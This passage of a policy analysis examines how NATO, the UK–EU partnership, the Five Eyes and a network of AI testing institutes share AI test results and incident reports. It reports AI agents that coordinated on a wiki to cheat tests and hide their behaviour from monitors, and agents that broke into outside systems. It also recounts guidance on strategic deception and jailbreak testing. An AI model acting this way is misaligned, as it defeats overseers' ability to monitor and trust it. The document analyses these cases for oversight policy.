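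The NATO UNCLASSIFIED marking can limit the distribution of even fairly modest material. The NATO Science and Technology Organization's *NATO Chief Scientist Report* (2022), which reviews the organization's AI research from 2010 to 2021, carries that marking. A copy is now public on a document-sharing website, so the restriction did not achieve much in this case.

NATO has tried to increase data sharing. Nguyen described a pilot for an Alliance Data Sharing Ecosystem that would start with public and unclassified information. One proposed version would pool maritime data, such as ship-tracking signals, satellite images and sonar. Better training and test data would help members check their models. Starting with unclassified data makes sense, but it leaves out the records that governments are most reluctant to share.

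More recent policy puts more emphasis on protection. On 4 December 2026 the members approved NATO's first Research Security Policy, which according to NATO (2026) aims to protect its science and technology work and preserve its technological advantage. Kunertova recommends hiding sensitive AI assets from adversaries in a "black box", while keeping NATO's own systems accountable internally. These two aims are compatible if members can still inspect those assets. But a government that wants to hide a weakness from Russia may decide it is safest to hide it from the other 31 members too.

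### Faster purchases in 2025 and 2026

At The Hague in 2025, NATO leaders endorsed a Rapid Adoption Action Plan to bring new technology into the armed forces within 24 months. The plan encourages members to accept more risk but also provides for NATO standards of approval, which should make it easier to trust products that meet them.

NATO applied this idea most clearly at its Ankara summit in July 2026, where members announced more than $40 billion of investment in counter-drone equipment over five years and a marketplace for systems that are "NATO-tested" and compatible with each other. Governments buying the same product there would have reason to ask for the same test report.

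NATO has not published the tests behind the label. They might measure how often a system misses a drone or fires at a civilian aircraft, or they might mainly check that it connects to NATO networks. A pass would also give buyers much less information than the full results, since a system that barely met the standard would carry the same label as one that passed easily.

At the Ankara summit, NATO (2026) released its first public list of innovation priorities, which covers large land formations, air and missile defence, deep strike, medical evacuation and logistics. AI could contribute to all five, but AI testing is not listed as a priority in itself.

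NATO (2026) announced that DIANA signed an agreement with Ukraine in October 2026 to develop and test technologies together. This could be valuable for safety because Ukrainian forces see how equipment behaves under jamming and enemy fire. NATO members can learn from the failures only if the partners share test records as well as successful products.

NATO also buys AI for its own headquarters. In March 2025 it acquired a version of the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir, six months after setting out what it needed. The software combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff plan operations and identify targets. NITECH, a magazine about NATO technology, lists a Task Force Maven at the alliance's military headquarters.

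A shared purchase like this makes shared testing easier. The 2021 strategy calls for a risk assessment before NATO deploys such a system, and the review board's rules call for periodic self-assessments afterwards. NATO should therefore have records that do not belong to any one member. It has not published them, and classification or Palantir's trade secrets might still make them hard for a national laboratory to obtain. If a member bought its own version, its test results would again be national information.

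### The AI Partnership for Defense

The United States has also led a looser group that includes countries outside NATO. The Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center launched the AI Partnership for Defense with 13 countries in September 2020. Germany, the Netherlands and Singapore joined in 2021. Of these 16 countries, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea are not in NATO.

Officials used the partnership to compare ways of applying ethical principles and preparing their forces for AI. It could include Asian allies without any treaty changes, but it lacked NATO's common system for protecting classified files, so it was better suited to sharing general lessons than detailed results from weapons tests.

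The Pentagon absorbed the centre into its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office in 2022, and it is unclear whether the partnership's members still meet. The same office represents the United States in the bilateral AI partnership that Britain announced in September 2026.

### Are common standards enough?

NATO has long helped its members agree on standards such as ammunition sizes and radio procedures. There is a good case that it should do the same for AI testing, since common methods make shared results comparable. A small defence ministry can also copy a method it could not have afforded to develop. Members can gain these benefits without revealing secrets.

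A government can endorse a principle without showing anyone that its systems meet it. For example, according to ICDS's *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from an Estonian think tank, European members assumed that American policy would stay within the agreed principles and that AI-enabled weapons they bought from the United States would continue to comply. But under the second Trump administration, according to the brief, the United States set aside many of the concerns behind NATO's AI strategy and put speed first.

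This gives European buyers less reason to rely on the assumption, though it does not prove that any American weapon became less safe. Buyers cannot tell from the principles alone whether a particular weapon complies. They could tell from test results, at least if they knew how the Americans had obtained them. A buyer could use the reliability principle to demand those results in a contract, which would make the principle much more useful.

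Public evidence suggests that NATO has helped its members share research and methods, especially those with few AI specialists of their own. There is little sign that it has helped them share test results or incident data. Common methods also do not always produce compatible systems. The NATO Association of Canada's *Parallel Progress, Divergent Systems* argues that the alliance's work on data, AI-driven autonomy and joint operations is advancing quickly but not coherently.

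ICDS wants European members to be able to use advanced military AI without the United States. They would then have to do more of the testing themselves, and few of them could afford to do it alone.

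## The UK–EU defence partnership and the EU's civilian AI rules

Britain is an obvious partner for European governments that want to test military AI without American help, because it has both AISI and an experienced defence laboratory. But Britain left the European Union in 2020 and must now negotiate access to EU defence projects. Unlike NATO and AUKUS, the EU can legally require AI companies to report serious incidents. In principle, Britain could therefore learn about AI risks from the EU through either defence officials or civilian regulators.

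### The 2025 partnership

British and EU leaders agreed a Security and Defence Partnership on 19 May 2025, at the first UK–EU summit. The text, published by the UK government as *Security and defence partnership between the European Union and the United Kingdom* (2025), has 62 paragraphs on subjects from sea lanes to climate change. Under paragraph 30, the only one that mentions AI, the two sides "will exchange on security and resilience of emerging disruptive technologies", including international efforts to govern the responsible use of AI in security and defence.

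To "exchange on" a subject means to talk about it, so officials could meet this commitment by comparing their positions on autonomous weapons before a UN conference. The paragraph does not refer to test results, incident data or frontier models.

The partnership is a political document with no ratification clause, no deadlines for results and no procedure for settling disputes. Its firmest commitments are to certain meetings, which the two sides "will" hold, while they will only "explore" lending each other staff or linking Britain to the European Defence Agency. The EU's foreign policy chief sees the British foreign and defence secretaries every six months, and senior officials hold a security and defence dialogue every year. Separate dialogues cover cyber issues, counter-terrorism and weapons proliferation. There is no separate dialogue on AI, though officials could raise a model's hacking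 ability in the cyber talks.

Paragraph 46 covers exchanges of "situational awareness and threat assessments", including classified ones. A British assessment that Russian hackers were using a particular AI model would fit that description well, but a test showing that the same model deceives its supervisors would fit less well because it involves no hostile state.

AI was a minor part of the deal. OSW (2025), a Polish think tank, thought the most important elements were British participation in EU missions and access to EU defence industry programmes. Analysts quoted in Shephard Media's *New UK-EU defence pact misses concrete details despite ambitious “first step”* thought the agreement did not go far enough even on political and industrial cooperation.

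### Defence funding and the 2026 summit

British industry stood to gain most from Security Action for Europe (SAFE), a €150 billion programme of loans for military equipment. Britain stayed out after talks failed, according to the Danish newspaper B.T.'s *EU og Storbritannien arbejder på styrket forsvarssamarbejde før topmøde* (2026). On 29 October 2026 the European Commission invited member states to apply for a second round worth €21.3 billion, according to The Brussels Times' *EU’s €21.3b SAFE loans seek defence upgrades, co-operation with Ukraine* (2026). A few days later Wes Streeting, the British defence secretary, said Britain was open to joining a new round if the terms were right.

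Britain has done better on Ukraine. In July, the Prime Minister's Office announced that British firms would have access to contracts under the EU's €90 billion loan to Ukraine (*Prime Minister secures Ukraine defence deal backing British jobs and industry*, 2026). But on the eve of the second summit in November, Modern Diplomacy's *Britain Has a Seat at Europe's Table* (2026) described Britain as a "third-country supplier" to EU defence.

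Funding indirectly affects safety knowledge. Britain misses some chances for shared testing by staying out of SAFE's joint purchases, but the loss is modest because a British company can still show its test results to a European customer.

UK–EU defence projects can move slowly even after they are agreed. The EU authorised Britain's entry to a scheme for moving troops and equipment across Europe in November 2022. Four years later, Britain was still "progressing" its membership of that scheme and a second one on logistics, according to Dunlop (2026), in *UK joining EU military mobility projects at no cost*. A new arrangement for sharing AI test results is therefore unlikely to be quick.

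At the second summit, on 20 November 2026, UK and EU leaders declared that they were implementing the defence partnership (Council of the European Union, *Joint Statement of the European Union and the United Kingdom*, 2026). They also agreed to cooperate more on AI, but *FAQ*, Edwicker's (2026) summary for the campaign group Best for Britain, describes this commitment alongside economic policy and Britain's coming G20 presidency. The two sides plan to launch a civilian Digital Partnership in early 2027. It could cover AI safety, although they have not settled its structure (Shepherd, *UK-EU ‘digital partnership’ proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders*, 2026).

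Eight days before the summit, Britain signed a statement on AI with Norway, which is in NATO but not the EU. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers defence and AI security together. Britain can therefore combine the two when dealing with a single government, but this is harder with the EU, where different officials handle defence and AI regulation under different laws.

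### The agreement on classified information

The binding part of the relationship is a treaty on classified information, which predates the partnership. Britain and the EU concluded it in 2020, alongside their post-Brexit trade deal. The Council of the European Union's *Agreement between the European Union and the United Kingdom* (2021) applies only to information that carries a security classification, so it doesn't cover an unmarked test report, however sensitive the contents.

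On the EU side, the agreement covers the European Commission, the Council, the diplomatic service and three related bodies. The AI Office, which supervises frontier models under EU law, is part of the Commission, so Britain could send the office a secret test report directly, which NATO's rules would not allow. The agreement does not cover the European Defence Agency, so the Commission would need Britain's written consent before passing the report to that agency.

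Suppose that the British Ministry of Defence found a way to make a commercial model reveal how to disable air-defence radars, and wanted to warn the Commission. The process would go roughly as follows:

1. The ministry confirms that there is an official need to send the report. The Ministry of Defence's *Exchange of Classified Information with the European Union* (2021) makes this a condition for releasing its classified information to EU institutions.
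2. The British mission in Brussels delivers the report to the Commission's registry. Any electronic copy has to be encrypted.
3. The Commission protects the report at the equivalent EU level, with the usual limits on who may read it.
4. The Commission asks for Britain's written approval before showing the report to anyone outside the agreement.

The fourth step could be a serious problem for safety, because the Commission could not tell the developer about the flaw until Britain agreed, and the developer is best placed to repair the model. The Commission also needs Britain's consent to use the report for a new purpose. If Britain had supplied it for a threat assessment, the AI Office could not use it as evidence against the developer without that consent.

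A smaller difficulty is that Britain has no classification level equivalent to the EU's CONFIDENTIAL, so it normally protects these documents as SECRET, even though the EU considers them less sensitive.

Under Article 1, the treaty is not "a basis to compel the provision or exchange of classified information". Its duties begin only once one side has decided to share something, so Britain or the EU could send nothing about AI and still comply fully. The agreement removes one obstacle to sharing but gives neither side a new reason to share. There are good reasons for this limit, since few intelligence agencies would accept a treaty that let a foreign institution demand their files, and a government may hold secrets that belong to a third country.

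### The military exclusion in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, creates a duty to report, but only for civilian AI. Article 2 excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by an army or a private contractor. National security remains the member states' responsibility, and the Act's preamble also cites the international law that governs armed conflict.

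The word "exclusively" means that a drone's targeting software is outside the Act if only armies use it. If the manufacturer also sells the software to the coastguard for finding lost swimmers, the Act applies to the civilian product. The same fault could then lead to a mandatory report for the civilian product and a classified memo, or nothing, for the military one.

Article 55 sets the main duty for frontier models. It covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, and requires their developers to track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of fundamental rights protections, or serious harm to property or the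 environment. Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that selects job applicants, have a separate duty to report to national authorities.

It is less clear how the Act applies when an army uses a commercial model. The developer has duties because it sells the model in the EU, but the Act does not cover the military system built on that model. If the system failed in a secret operation, the developer might never hear of it. Even if it did, it could argue that it had nothing to report.

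### Where an incident report may go

Article 78 of the Act requires the AI Office to protect trade secrets and other confidential information in the reports it receives about frontier models. It also allows the Commission to share confidential information with "regulatory authorities" in countries outside the EU, as long as an arrangement guarantees adequate confidentiality.

AISI does not obviously qualify, because it tests models but does not regulate them. The treaty on classified information doesn't solve the problem either, since an ordinary company report is not classified. The Commission could classify a report that described, for instance, a working attack on power stations and send it to the UK under the treaty, but AISI would then have to handle the report as a state secret. The Commission could not honestly classify a report just to avoid the confidentiality rules.

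Britain's defence ministry would face the same difficulties. A defence ministry inside the EU is better placed because a national authority might be able to brief it under national law. The military exclusion determines which systems the Act regulates, and does not by itself forbid soldiers from reading a report about a civilian system. Article 78 also allows for official warnings, including across borders, so the AI Office could probably tell Britain, without handing over the company's full account, that a certain kind of agent was evading its monitors.

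The simplest legal route is for the developer to send AISI a copy of its own report directly, without involving the EU institutions. Developers can generally do this, and the Act does not prevent it, but the drawback is that the developer decides whether to share the report.

### The German wiki incident

In 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing spent about two months using DseWiki, a nearly dormant German programming wiki, as a message board. They swapped advice on cheating in the tests, hacking and hiding their behaviour from human monitors. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes the findings of the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers who attributed more than 15,000 edits to AI agents. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". When the wiki's moderators began deleting pages in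 June, one agent posted directions to a backup page.

OpenAI had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document that explains how developers can meet their duties under the Act. Its safety chapter has applied since August 2025. Nolan attributes reporting deadlines of two and fifteen days to the Act itself, but the Act requires only that there be no undue delay, and the code supplies the numbers:

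| Type of incident | Deadline after the developer becomes aware | Does the wiki incident fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | No |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Doubtful, since anyone could edit the wiki |
| Death | 10 days | No |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | Doubtful, since the known damage was mostly unwanted text |

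The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* concludes that the incident exposed a gap in the European rules, which do not cover misalignment (AI behaviour that departs from what people intended) that causes neither a security incident nor measurable harm. An agent that breaks into a government website, as OpenAI's agents did in Australia, is much easier to classify.

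The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists loss of control among the main risks that developers must assess, but its reporting deadlines, oddly, depend on harm that has already happened. Agents that coordinate to deceive their monitors are evidence of this risk, even if they harm only a neglected website. Aviation authorities, by contrast, collect reports of near misses so that they can learn from them before a crash.

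OpenAI could also have cited the Act's general exemption for research and testing before a model reaches the market. But the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and OpenAI's agents, though they were taking tests, were writing to a real website that belonged to someone else. A signatory to the code would have had trouble relying on the exemption, because the code's reporting commitment covers the whole life of a model. The code also calls for developers to update their safety report on a model when new facts undermine its conclusions, and such an update might have suited this case better than an incident report.

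### Who knew, and when

The European Commission confirmed on 7 September 2026 that OpenAI had reported the incident to the EU, but would not say when the report had arrived.

| Who | When they knew | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DseWiki's moderators | By June | They began deleting the agents' pages |
| OpenAI staff | Probably before the activity stopped | Visitors linked to OpenAI web addresses came to the site, and the agents' posts then ended abruptly |
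| OpenAI's leaders | Weeks before the public | Reuters' reporting, as described by The Next Web |
| European Commission | By 7 September | Its own confirmation to the press |
| The public | Early September | Reuters' first story |

If "weeks" meant three or more, even the longest deadline in the code would have passed before the news broke. That would matter only if the event fell within one of the four categories, and OpenAI may have filed its report early. According to Nolan, unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees and said it considered the episode similar to cases of misalignment it had already disclosed.

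American politicians learned less than the Commission did. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July, Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said the company had refused to answer. The United States had no law requiring OpenAI, an American company, to disclose such incidents.

No public account suggests that the Commission passed the report to AISI or to any defence ministry. Britain may have learned of the incident directly from OpenAI, or only from news reports.

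### Defence officials or civilian regulators

There is a reasonable case for using the defence partnership. The UK and EU already have a secure way to exchange secrets, and their ministers meet regularly. The partnership also suits some AI risks. If a hostile state were using a stolen model to attack both British and German power grids, the evidence would probably come from intelligence agencies, and the AI Office's incident forms would be of little use. The Act excludes military AI, so there is no civilian channel for reporting its failures. British firms working under the Ukraine loan may learn of such failures, and defence officials are well placed to exchange the lessons.

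But most of what governments want to know about frontier models comes from their developers, and a defence partnership does not oblige developers to disclose it. The wiki report reached Brussels through a civilian reporting system. A defence channel might have made it less useful, because if officials had classified its account of how agents hide from their monitors, they could not have shared it freely with the researchers and companies trying to build better monitors.

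Civilian regulation also has weaknesses. A company may speak more openly to an institute that cannot punish it than to a regulator that can fine it. The EU's reporting categories are too narrow, and its confidentiality rules can keep a report in Brussels almost as effectively as a secrecy marking would. But voluntary access can be withdrawn. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach depended on OpenAI's goodwill for continued access. AISI has more standing than a small non-profit, but its access also depends on companies' goodwill.

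For commercial AI, the civilian route looks clearly better, and the planned Digital Partnership is the most promising place to improve it. Britain and the EU already belong to the same Network of AI testing bodies, so their specialists can compare methods. They appear to lack a confidentiality arrangement that would let the AI Office send incident reports to AISI even though AISI is not a regulator. The Act may need an amendment before the Commission can share full reports, but the two sides could start with short warnings that contain no trade secrets.

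## The Five Eyes: public AI warnings from intelligence partners

The Five Eyes countries already publish short warnings about AI that contain no trade secrets. Anyone can read them, including governments outside the alliance. But most of the agencies that write them are part of the intelligence community, and readers tend to get the warning without the evidence behind it.

### Why the agencies can publish together

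The Five Eyes grew out of British and American cooperation on intercepted messages in the 1940s. In Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, the national cyber security agency is part of the organisation that intercepts foreign communications. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), for example, belongs to GCHQ. The United States divides the work between the National Security Agency (NSA), which also intercepts communications, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian body. Most of the people who write the public advice therefore work for organisations that have exchanged secrets for decades.

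A joint notice also needs few approvals. Six agency heads can agree on a text without a treaty, a budget or the consent of 32 governments, and the text commits nobody to anything. The usual drafting time is unclear, but the five countries published a long guide to AI agents in May 2026 and a statement on frontier models in June.

Shared intelligence is different because it is subject to originator control, which means the agency that produced it decides whether others can publish it. Suppose British analysts intercept messages in which a criminal gang describes using an AI model to break into hospitals, and their report quotes the messages and names the gang and the model. Cleared American and Australian staff could read the report but could not publish it without British permission. A joint notice based on it might say only that criminals are using AI to find software flaws faster and that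 hospitals should install updates sooner.

Some of the joint documents, such as the NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), are labeled TLP:CLEAR. Under the Traffic Light Protocol, a voluntary scheme, this label means that anyone may share the document. A government can sign such a document without having seen secret evidence for it, and there may be no such evidence.

### The June 2026 statement

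On 22 June, the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026) published a three-page statement on frontier AI and cyberattacks. Six officials signed it: Stephanie Crowe for Australia, Rajiv Gupta for Canada, Catriona Robinson for New Zealand, Richard Horne for Britain, and Nick Andersen (CISA) and David Imbordino (NSA) for the United States. Andersen was the only one from outside the signals-intelligence agencies.

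The agencies expected frontier models to exceed the industry's current expectations and to transform both attack and defence. They added: "The timeline is not years, it is months." They did not specify what would happen within months, and readers interpreted the statement differently. In *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats*, Muncaster (2026) took it to mean that the transformation itself would come within months. In *Five Eyes alliance warns frontier AI cyber threats are ‘months’ away*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that models capable of serious cyber harm were "months away" from public availability, which the agencies never wrote. New Zealand's NCSC (2026) said in *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action on AI* that frontier AI could already find and exploit flaws at unprecedented speed.

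Near the end of the statement, the agencies also made a weaker claim, that assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated in months. If dangerous models already exist, a company should act today, but if its assumptions are only becoming outdated faster, reviewing its plans every quarter instead of every year may be enough.

The agencies gave no evidence for their forecast. They named no model, test or attack, and cited no research. They wrote that adversaries were already using AI to move faster, but gave no example. They also proposed no way to measure the change, so it will be hard to tell afterwards whether they were right.

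They were much clearer about what they wanted. They asked leaders to assess their risks, put basic security first, give their cyber staff authority and money, and keep up with new guidance. They also listed five practical actions:

1. Limit access to systems, and isolate those that do not need to be online.
2. Install security updates faster.
3. Deal with old systems that the manufacturer no longer supports.
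4. Restrict who can reach critical systems, and check permissions regularly.
5. Rehearse the response to a breach, on the assumption that one will happen.

The agencies acknowledged that none of this was new. They also encouraged organisations to use AI themselves, for instance to find vulnerabilities earlier.

Most organisations would benefit from these steps even if the forecast were wrong, so the advice needs little evidence. Evidence matters more when following the advice is expensive. A water company might be able to update its control software only during its planned annual shutdown. To decide whether to shut down early, it would want to know how much faster attackers had become, but the statement contains no estimate.

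### Joint guidance since 2023

The agencies had published at least six earlier joint documents on AI security:

| Published | Subject | Countries behind it |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Building AI systems securely | All five, plus 13 others |
| January 2024 | Using AI in a business | Australia and international partners |
| April 2024 | Running AI systems built by someone else | All five |
| May 2025 | Protecting the data that AI systems use | Australia, New Zealand, UK, US |
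| December 2025 | AI in industrial control systems | Australia, US and international partners |
| May 2026 | AI agents | All five |

Britain's NCSC led the first document, with CISA as its main partner. CISA (2023) counted 23 organisations that "co-sealed" it, meaning they put their names to it. The UK NCSC's *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security* lists agencies from Chile, Czechia, Estonia, France, Germany, Israel, Italy, Japan, Nigeria, Norway, Poland, Singapore and South Korea among the signatories. Six of these 13 countries are not in NATO, and Japan, Singapore and South Korea fell outside all three alliance markings in the power-station example.

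The UK NCSC's *Guidelines for secure AI system development* also lists 17 companies and research bodies as contributors, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Involving developers was sensible because they knew more about their models than any of the governments did.

The next document, from January 2024, advised medium-sized and large organisations. The Australian Signals Directorate's *New guidance for engaging with artificial intelligence* (2024) described it as co-sealed with "the international intelligence community", an unusual phrase for a guide for businesses.

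Later lists of signatories were often shorter. All the agencies named in CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) come from the five countries. The NSA's published list for the May 2025 data guidance omits Canada. The December 2025 principles came from Australia and the United States "alongside international partners", according to Digital Policy Alert's *Australia* entry. Only Five Eyes agencies signed the two 2026 documents. The agencies may have wanted to move faster with fewer partners, or other countries may have preferred to publish their own advice.

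### Advice, threats, tests and incidents

All seven documents, including the June statement, give advice. Comparing the first with the two most recent shows how little the rest of the mix has changed:

| Kind of content | November 2023 guidelines | May 2026 guide to agents | June 2026 statement | Number of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Threat information | Types of attack | Types of attack and misbehaviour | General trends | 3 |
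| Test results | No | No | No | 0 |
| Incident data | No | No, only invented scenarios | No | 0 |

The threat information is general. The 2023 guidelines, for example, explain that attackers can corrupt a model's training data or use "prompt injection", inserting instructions into the material a model reads. This is useful to a developer who has never heard of these attacks, but the guidelines do not say how often the attacks succeed or which defences work best.

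The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which all five countries wrote together, goes further and recommends using AI agents, which can act with little supervision, only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. In one of its scenarios, a company lets an agent approve purchases and gives it broad access to the company's finances, email and contracts. An attacker breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's permissions and approves payments. The logs look normal because the attacker made every change through the agent's own account.

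This clearly explains a real weakness, but the company and the attack are invented. With data from an actual case, a security team could check how long the attacker went unnoticed and which alarm eventually worked.

The guide also covers agents that misbehave without any attacker. For example, an agent told to keep a server running as much as possible might turn off security updates because they require a restart. The agencies add that some AI systems have shown a capacity for "strategic deception", such as hiding what they can do, and that agents may behave differently during testing. These claims are the closest the three documents come to reporting test results, but the agencies do not name the systems there or say how often they deceived anyone.

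The agencies acknowledge that small changes in the wording of a test can change its result, and that tests only partly capture the conditions of real use. They conclude that these limitations can make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. They ask researchers and security staff to share evaluation findings, but they include none of their own.

### Reasons for leaving out the evidence

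The agencies gave no reason in the June statement for leaving out their sources. Their general rules and earlier advice suggest several.

The 2009 order allows American officials to classify intelligence sources and methods. If the agencies had quoted the hospital gang's messages, the gang would have learned that someone was reading them and probably moved to another channel.

Test results can help attackers too. In the 2023 guidelines, the UK NCSC and its partners tell organisations to track their AI logs and assessments, including information about "potentially unsafe capabilities and failure modes", and to recognise where access to these would help an attacker. They were advising companies, but a government could apply the same reasoning to its own tests. It might also have promised a developer that it would keep the results private.

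These are good reasons to hide an informant or a working attack, but much weaker reasons for not describing the kind of evidence at all. The agencies could have attached a level of confidence to their judgements, as intelligence analysts often do. They could also have said, without exposing a source, whether they were relying on tests of unreleased models, attacks they had observed or the opinions of experts. There may have been little secret evidence to protect, and the forecast may have come mainly from public research.

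American agencies have published more pointed accusations about AI. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued an advisory accusing AI companies based in China of "industrial-scale distillation" of American models, which means training their own models on the American models' outputs. No allied agency co-published the advisory, and it concerned the copying of models more than their safety, but it shows that the agencies can make specific claims in public when they want to.

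### How far the knowledge spreads

The public warnings reach people outside the alliance. The day after the June statement, South Africa's Daily Maverick published the Reuters article *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber risk* (2026). Australia's cyber agency hosts the 2023 UK NCSC guidelines in Tok Pisin, a language of Papua New Guinea, and in simplified Chinese. The translations may be mainly for people living in Australia, but anyone can use them. A ministry with two IT staff and no AI specialists can get a free checklist that several of the world's best-equipped cyber agencies have approved.

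A common warning also saves readers from comparing five slightly different ones. It may persuade a company's board to pay for security work that its staff have requested for years. Persuading boards is probably the main value of the June statement, since most security staff would already have known the advice.

But when the agencies publish a warning without evidence, readers have to trust them. Readers may mistake five signatures for five separate confirmations, because they cannot tell whether all five countries are relying on the same American test. If the forecast turns out to be exaggerated, readers may also take the next warning less seriously.

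A second objection is that cyber security crowds out research on how models behave. All three stated aims of the NSA's April 2024 guidance concern protecting AI systems from vulnerabilities and malicious activity. The June statement discusses what attackers will do with AI and does not mention models that cause harm on their own. The statement would have been poor preparation for the German wiki incident, in which no hacker was directing OpenAI's agents.

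The May 2026 guide weakens this objection because it discusses deception and misunderstood goals at some length. The agencies still advise organisations to handle AI security within their existing cyber security frameworks, not as a separate discipline. That is practical for a hospital with a small IT team, but it works less well for an agent that misbehaves by itself, because passwords and updates do little to change what the agent is trying to do. The agencies concede that controls designed for people do not always work on AI agents. There is no good evidence that their work has taken money or staff away from research on model behaviour, so "crowding out" is too strong a term, but the public warnings cover less of the subject than their prominence might suggest.

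The governments may share more in private. The Five Country Ministerial (2024), a meeting of the five countries' security ministers, reported sharing information about how each government was setting up its rules for managing AI risk. The Five Country Ministerial (2026), held in Sydney in August, focused more on the models themselves. The ministers discussed which characteristics of a model might call for extra government scrutiny, and shared lessons from national tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through an imagined emergency. They also committed to working with industry on "timely access to frontier models".

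The ministers did not list worrying model characteristics in their communiqué or describe what went wrong in the exercises, though both would be valuable safety knowledge. They also did not mention exchanging test results, which Britain and Canada cover in a separate civilian partnership.

The alliance was probably not essential for the public advice. Thirteen countries outside it signed the 2023 guidelines, and any of the five could have published most of the later advice alone. The alliance could matter more for the private exchanges, where partners need to trust each other with secrets. The agencies call their partnership "deep and transparent", which may be true among the five, but the public cannot check how much they tell each other about AI.

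## The civilian network of AI testing institutes

The ten members of the Network have published much more about what they exchange than the Five Eyes agencies have, including individual test questions and their own coding errors. They work together through civilian bodies, and five of them (the European Union, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea) do not belong to AUKUS, NATO or the Five Eyes. Comparing the Network with these alliances therefore helps show how much an alliance adds to sharing.

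### Founding and change of name

Governments launched the Network at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Germany and Italy signed the founding statement but take part only through the European Union. In September, the United States announced that Kenya would be the final member for the time being, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). The members first met in San Francisco that November.

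China has never been a member of the network. Before the San Francisco meeting, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) warned in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that the United States and its allies might be reluctant to admit the Chinese government. They suggested inviting individual Chinese researchers and university centres as associates or observers.

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, dropped "safety" from the Network's name and made Britain its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. NIST, the American standards agency that includes CAISI, said in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI's aims in the Network included promoting practices that "counter authoritarian influence".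 Although the Network is civilian, it is hardly neutral, and it seems unlikely to invite China.

### The 2024 pilot

In October and November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download. They used public benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. One contained school maths problems, and another contained questions about short texts, including some whose answers were not in the texts.

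The institutes knew that these benchmarks were too easy to reveal much about the model. They wanted to find out whether three teams would get the same result, and at first they did not:

| Institute | Maths (% correct) | Reading (F1 score) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| US | 96.4 | 82.7 |

The F1 score is 2PR/(P + R). P is the share of the model's answer that is correct, and R is the share of the correct answer that the model gave.

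To explain the gap in maths, the teams exchanged code and logs and read the model's answers together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* attributes the gap to differences in how much the teams let the model write and in how their software picked out its final answer. If a model needs 400 words to work out an answer and the tester stops it at 300, the tester records a failure on a problem the model can solve.

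The gap in reading arose because the American team told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving the instructions it gave the model, while the other two teams kept theirs basic.

Such gaps would be more serious in a test of dangerous abilities. If a government restricted any model scoring above 92% on a hacking test, an error like Singapore's would let through a model that should have been restricted. An ally that received only the score could not find the mistake.

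The American institute also ran a test in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, and the members concluded that they needed native speakers to test it properly.

### The language test

Singapore led the next exercise in early 2025, and every member except the United States took part. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules).

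Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. Australia and Japan repeated the Mandarin and Japanese tests on slightly different set-ups. A third AI model graded the responses, and the institutes' staff checked its grades.

The human graders accepted 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaking. Surprisingly, the models did worse on privacy in English than in other languages.

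The AI grader disagreed with human graders on 18.9% of the Japanese responses and 15% of the Telugu ones. In one case, a user asked about running a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man. The model explained what the test would require and recommended legal advice. The AI grader accepted the response because it included a warning, but the human grader thought the detail encouraged the user to go ahead. An institute with no Telugu speakers would have had to rely on the AI grader.

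Translation also caused problems. Canada's team wrote its Cantonese prompts for Hong Kong but judged the answers in the context of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. As a result, some prompts no longer worked as tests of misuse.

### The agent test

The same nine members published a test of AI agents in July 2025, when the Network met in Vancouver. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on two strands, one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and the other on hacking.

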